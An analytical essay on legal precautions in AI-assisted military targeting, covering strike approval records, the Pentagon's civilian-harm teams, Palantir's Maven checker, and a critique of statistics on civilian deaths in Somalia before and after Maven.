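The proposed target is now the north yard, and the map of its surroundings must show the bus station, when people use it, and the homes behind it. Waiting until the last bus has left would protect passengers, but a night strike is not safer for everyone. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a study by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), which examined 884 air operations and found that night-time attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. A former Pentagon official told ARIJ that a targeted person may be easier to find at home at night, when children and other relatives may be there too.

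The check for indirect effects shows that a tank beneath the yard supplies fuel to the town's ambulances. The planners choose a smaller bomb and move the aim point away from the tank.

The commander records her reason for approving the strike: "Army lorries loaded ammunition in the north yard on 3 and 5 March. Strike after 23.00, when the buses have stopped." From this entry, the launch crew can tell that they should stop the attack if a bus is in the yard at 23.30, and an investigator can see what the commander believed. They could learn neither from an entry such as "validated military target", although it would satisfy a form.

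Any reviewer should be able to stop a strike until a named officer overrules her in writing, so that someone has to answer her concern before the weapon is launched. Commanders would still have the final say if they believed a junior analyst could not see how urgent the target was.

Warnings from software should work the same way. Straight Arrow News reported that, according to two of CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings about old records on Iran for "expediency". If the system had removed outdated targets from the day's list until someone checked them, busy staff would have had to act to include a doubtful target rather than to exclude it.

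### The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams

The US military built up a specialist staff for this kind of checking after the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The dead included seven children and an aid worker. Surveillance crews had watched the aid worker load water jugs into his car and mistaken the jugs for explosives. Just Security raises the possibility that software matched the jugs to patterns from earlier car bombs, but says it is impossible to know how the target was selected. The inspector general who investigated the strike cited confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

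In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan to reduce civilian harm. It created specialist posts in the regional commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into federal law that December. The plan also called for "red teams" to argue against the prevailing interpretation of the evidence. In Kabul, such a team might have suggested other explanations for what a man was loading into a car.

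The specialists propose safer options before a strike and help assess reports of harm afterwards. At its height the programme had about 200 people, roughly 30 of them at the centre, according to a ProPublica report relayed by Straight Arrow News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of it. The Los Angeles Times reports that several teams were cut by roughly 90 per cent, leaving fewer than 20 people. According to ProPublica's sources, US Central Command was left with one specialist out of ten and later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

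Ten specialists reviewing 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift would have had about seven minutes per target, too little for a proper review. A single specialist who started 30 days earlier would have had about 22 minutes per target and might have spotted the school. Leaving the team out of planning may therefore have mattered as much as the cuts.

Such teams are good practice, but no treaty requires them. An army without them must still take feasible precautions by other means.

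### AI as a second checker

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven. An unnamed person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it looks for factors that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and that it has "already caught some anomalies". The account gives no number of targets checked, errors missed or false alarms, and it doesn't specify the anomalies, which could range from a school to a misspelt place name.

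The function's value depends on which sources it reads. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended buildings have become civilian. For 6 of them, the main database contains a contradiction, such as two entries that list different uses for the same building. For another 8, the contrary evidence is in a separate system, and for the last 6 it appears only in new images. However good its model, a checker that reads only the main database can catch at most 6 of the 20 errors. Adding the separate system raises the limit to 14, and adding the new images raises it to 20.

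Such a checker might have flagged the Minab record as old even without data showing that the building was a school. The flag would have been useful if it had prompted someone to order a new image. If the checker had instead searched for other database entries about the building, it might have found only copies of the same mistake and reported that the sources agreed.

Using a second language model to check the first has a similar weakness. Two models trained on much the same material may both overlook a clinic in a long report, and they are more likely to miss it if they read the same summary. The checker should work from the original documents and list the ones it searched. It should be able only to block a target or refer it to a person. If staff treat the lack of an objection as approval, the check could encourage the same assumption some of them reportedly made about Maven before the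 war.

An obvious test is to run the function on the records as they stood on 27 February 2026 and see whether it flags the school. Its developers knew about that case when they built it, so they should also test it on past mistakes they haven't studied. Palantir and the Pentagon do not appear to have published such a test.

### The last check before launch

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive. Unlike the planning duties, this duty applies to anyone who can stop the attack, including a pilot or a launch crew. Drinkall reads Article 57 as requiring that people be able to intervene. This requirement is not explicit in the article, but a duty to suspend an attack would have little effect if nobody were able to suspend it.

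The duty to do everything feasible to verify the target largely prevents an attacker from using the phrase "becomes apparent" as an excuse not to look. If staff approved the north yard on Monday and the strike is on Thursday, someone should check before the strike whether the army still uses it, provided a drone or a recent image is available.

The check also has to allow for the weapon's travel time. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes about 55 minutes to cover 800 kilometres, long enough for a school to fill with pupils. The reviewer should ask who will be at the target when the missile arrives. Newer Tomahawks can receive instructions in flight, so the duty to cancel doesn't necessarily end at launch.

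A US drone strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows why a pause between weapons matters. A woman named Luul and her young daughter Mariam survived the first missile, but a second killed them both. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* argues that the crew could have stopped to look again before firing it. The strike team had mistaken the woman and child for an adult man, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Article 57(2)(b) would have required them to stop if they had recognised the mistake. They did not recognise it, so the stronger legal question is whether they could feasibly have looked again before firing the second missile.

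### Learning from the strike

Analysts usually assess whether a strike destroyed its target, but the images they use don't show who was inside. IHL has no general rule requiring an attacker to count civilian casualties. But if the attacker plans more strikes with the same software, assessing those casualties is arguably required, because the attacker needs to know about the software's errors to take feasible precautions.

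The standard of proof affects what the force learns. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* relays an Al Jazeera report about 10 to 12 alleged deaths near a Somali town in November 2025. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) confirmed strikes there on 14 and 15 November but said the evidence did not show that its strikes had probably caused the deaths. It did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. Its conclusion could be correct, because a monitoring network recorded 12 deaths from both ground fighting and air strikes between 16 and 18 November.

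A "more likely than not" standard is a poor way to measure a system's errors, though it may suit a decision about responsibility. Suppose a force receives ten reports of ten deaths each, and each report has a 40 per cent chance of being true. Under this standard, the force would reject all ten and record no deaths, although the expected total is 40. When testing software and correcting estimates, the force should keep the uncertain reports and give them partial weight.

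States must investigate possible war crimes by their forces. Hudson proposes that they also adopt a "stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. The ICRC has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality.

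An enemy could try to exploit such a rule by making false allegations, and a suspension could push staff into slower methods that are no more accurate. Suspending only the uses affected by the suspected fault would reduce both problems. After Minab, for example, a command could have stopped using old records to strike fixed buildings while still using Maven to track missile launchers. Turning Maven off would not have helped if staff had then copied the same records by hand.

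When analysts correct a record, they should also look for others with the same fault. If a school was walled off from one naval base, they should search for similar walls at other bases. They should send each correction to the target database, the no-strike list and any data used to train software, because correcting only one of them would repeat the problem with the 2019 note.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

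Better outcomes would be the best evidence that AI improves targeting, but few studies measure them. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017 (Shabibi 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

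| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death rate per strike. The rise from about 1 in 7 strikes to just over 1 in 5 could easily be chance. With so few strikes, a gap at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

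The rules also changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that US forces had needed near certainty that no civilians would be harmed before the declaration, but only reasonable certainty after it. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the administration moved the power to authorise strikes from the White House to lower-ranking commanders. Amnesty counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, so the increase began before Maven could have caused it.

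Many of the strikes in the "before" period therefore took place under the looser rules. A better comparison would use only strikes after March 2017 and divide them at December, so that the rules were similar on both sides. Even that could not isolate Maven's effect, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. ARIJ's larger study also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes, which makes the policy change a serious alternative explanation.

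The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars rated "fair". The comparison's minimum is 104 deaths for only four years, so the comparison probably includes reports with weaker support or uses revised data.

The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish. It claims there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, which seems correct. But the figures don't show that AI increased harm either, though a reader might infer that from the headline.

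### The case that AI can reduce civilian harm

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters of military AI promise more accurate operations and better compliance with IHL. In 2022, Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, and Andrew Ilachinski, his colleague at the Center for Naval Analyses, proposed that forces design AI to address the known causes of civilian harm. Software could warn that civilians have entered the area since the harm estimate was made, that a crew may have confused one vehicle with another, or that a protected emblem is visible.

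Lewis's argument is reasonable because people do miss such things, and software can process every part of a video without fatigue. But it concerns what AI could do if its designers made protection the goal. Maven's early models in Somalia were meant to find people and vehicles for analysts, so the Somalia figures are not evidence for or against Lewis's proposal.

A 2019 case from Syria shows the difference between detecting targets accurately and protecting civilians. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the vehicle was carrying farm workers home from an olive press. Two died and a third lost an arm, though the US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but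 nobody established who was in it. More accurate detection gave the commander another target but no information about whether attacking it was lawful. To protect the men, a tool would have had to look for signs that they were civilians or warn that their status was unknown.

Just Security recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting algorithms play a part in incidents of civilian harm. This would help investigate individual strikes, but a fair comparison of AI-assisted strikes with others also requires figures for strikes that harmed no civilians. For example, if 30 of 40 harmful strikes used AI, but so did 90 per cent of all strikes, then AI-assisted strikes caused harm less often than the others. The Pentagon would also have to publish the type of target and the rules in force, because AI may be used for easier cases.
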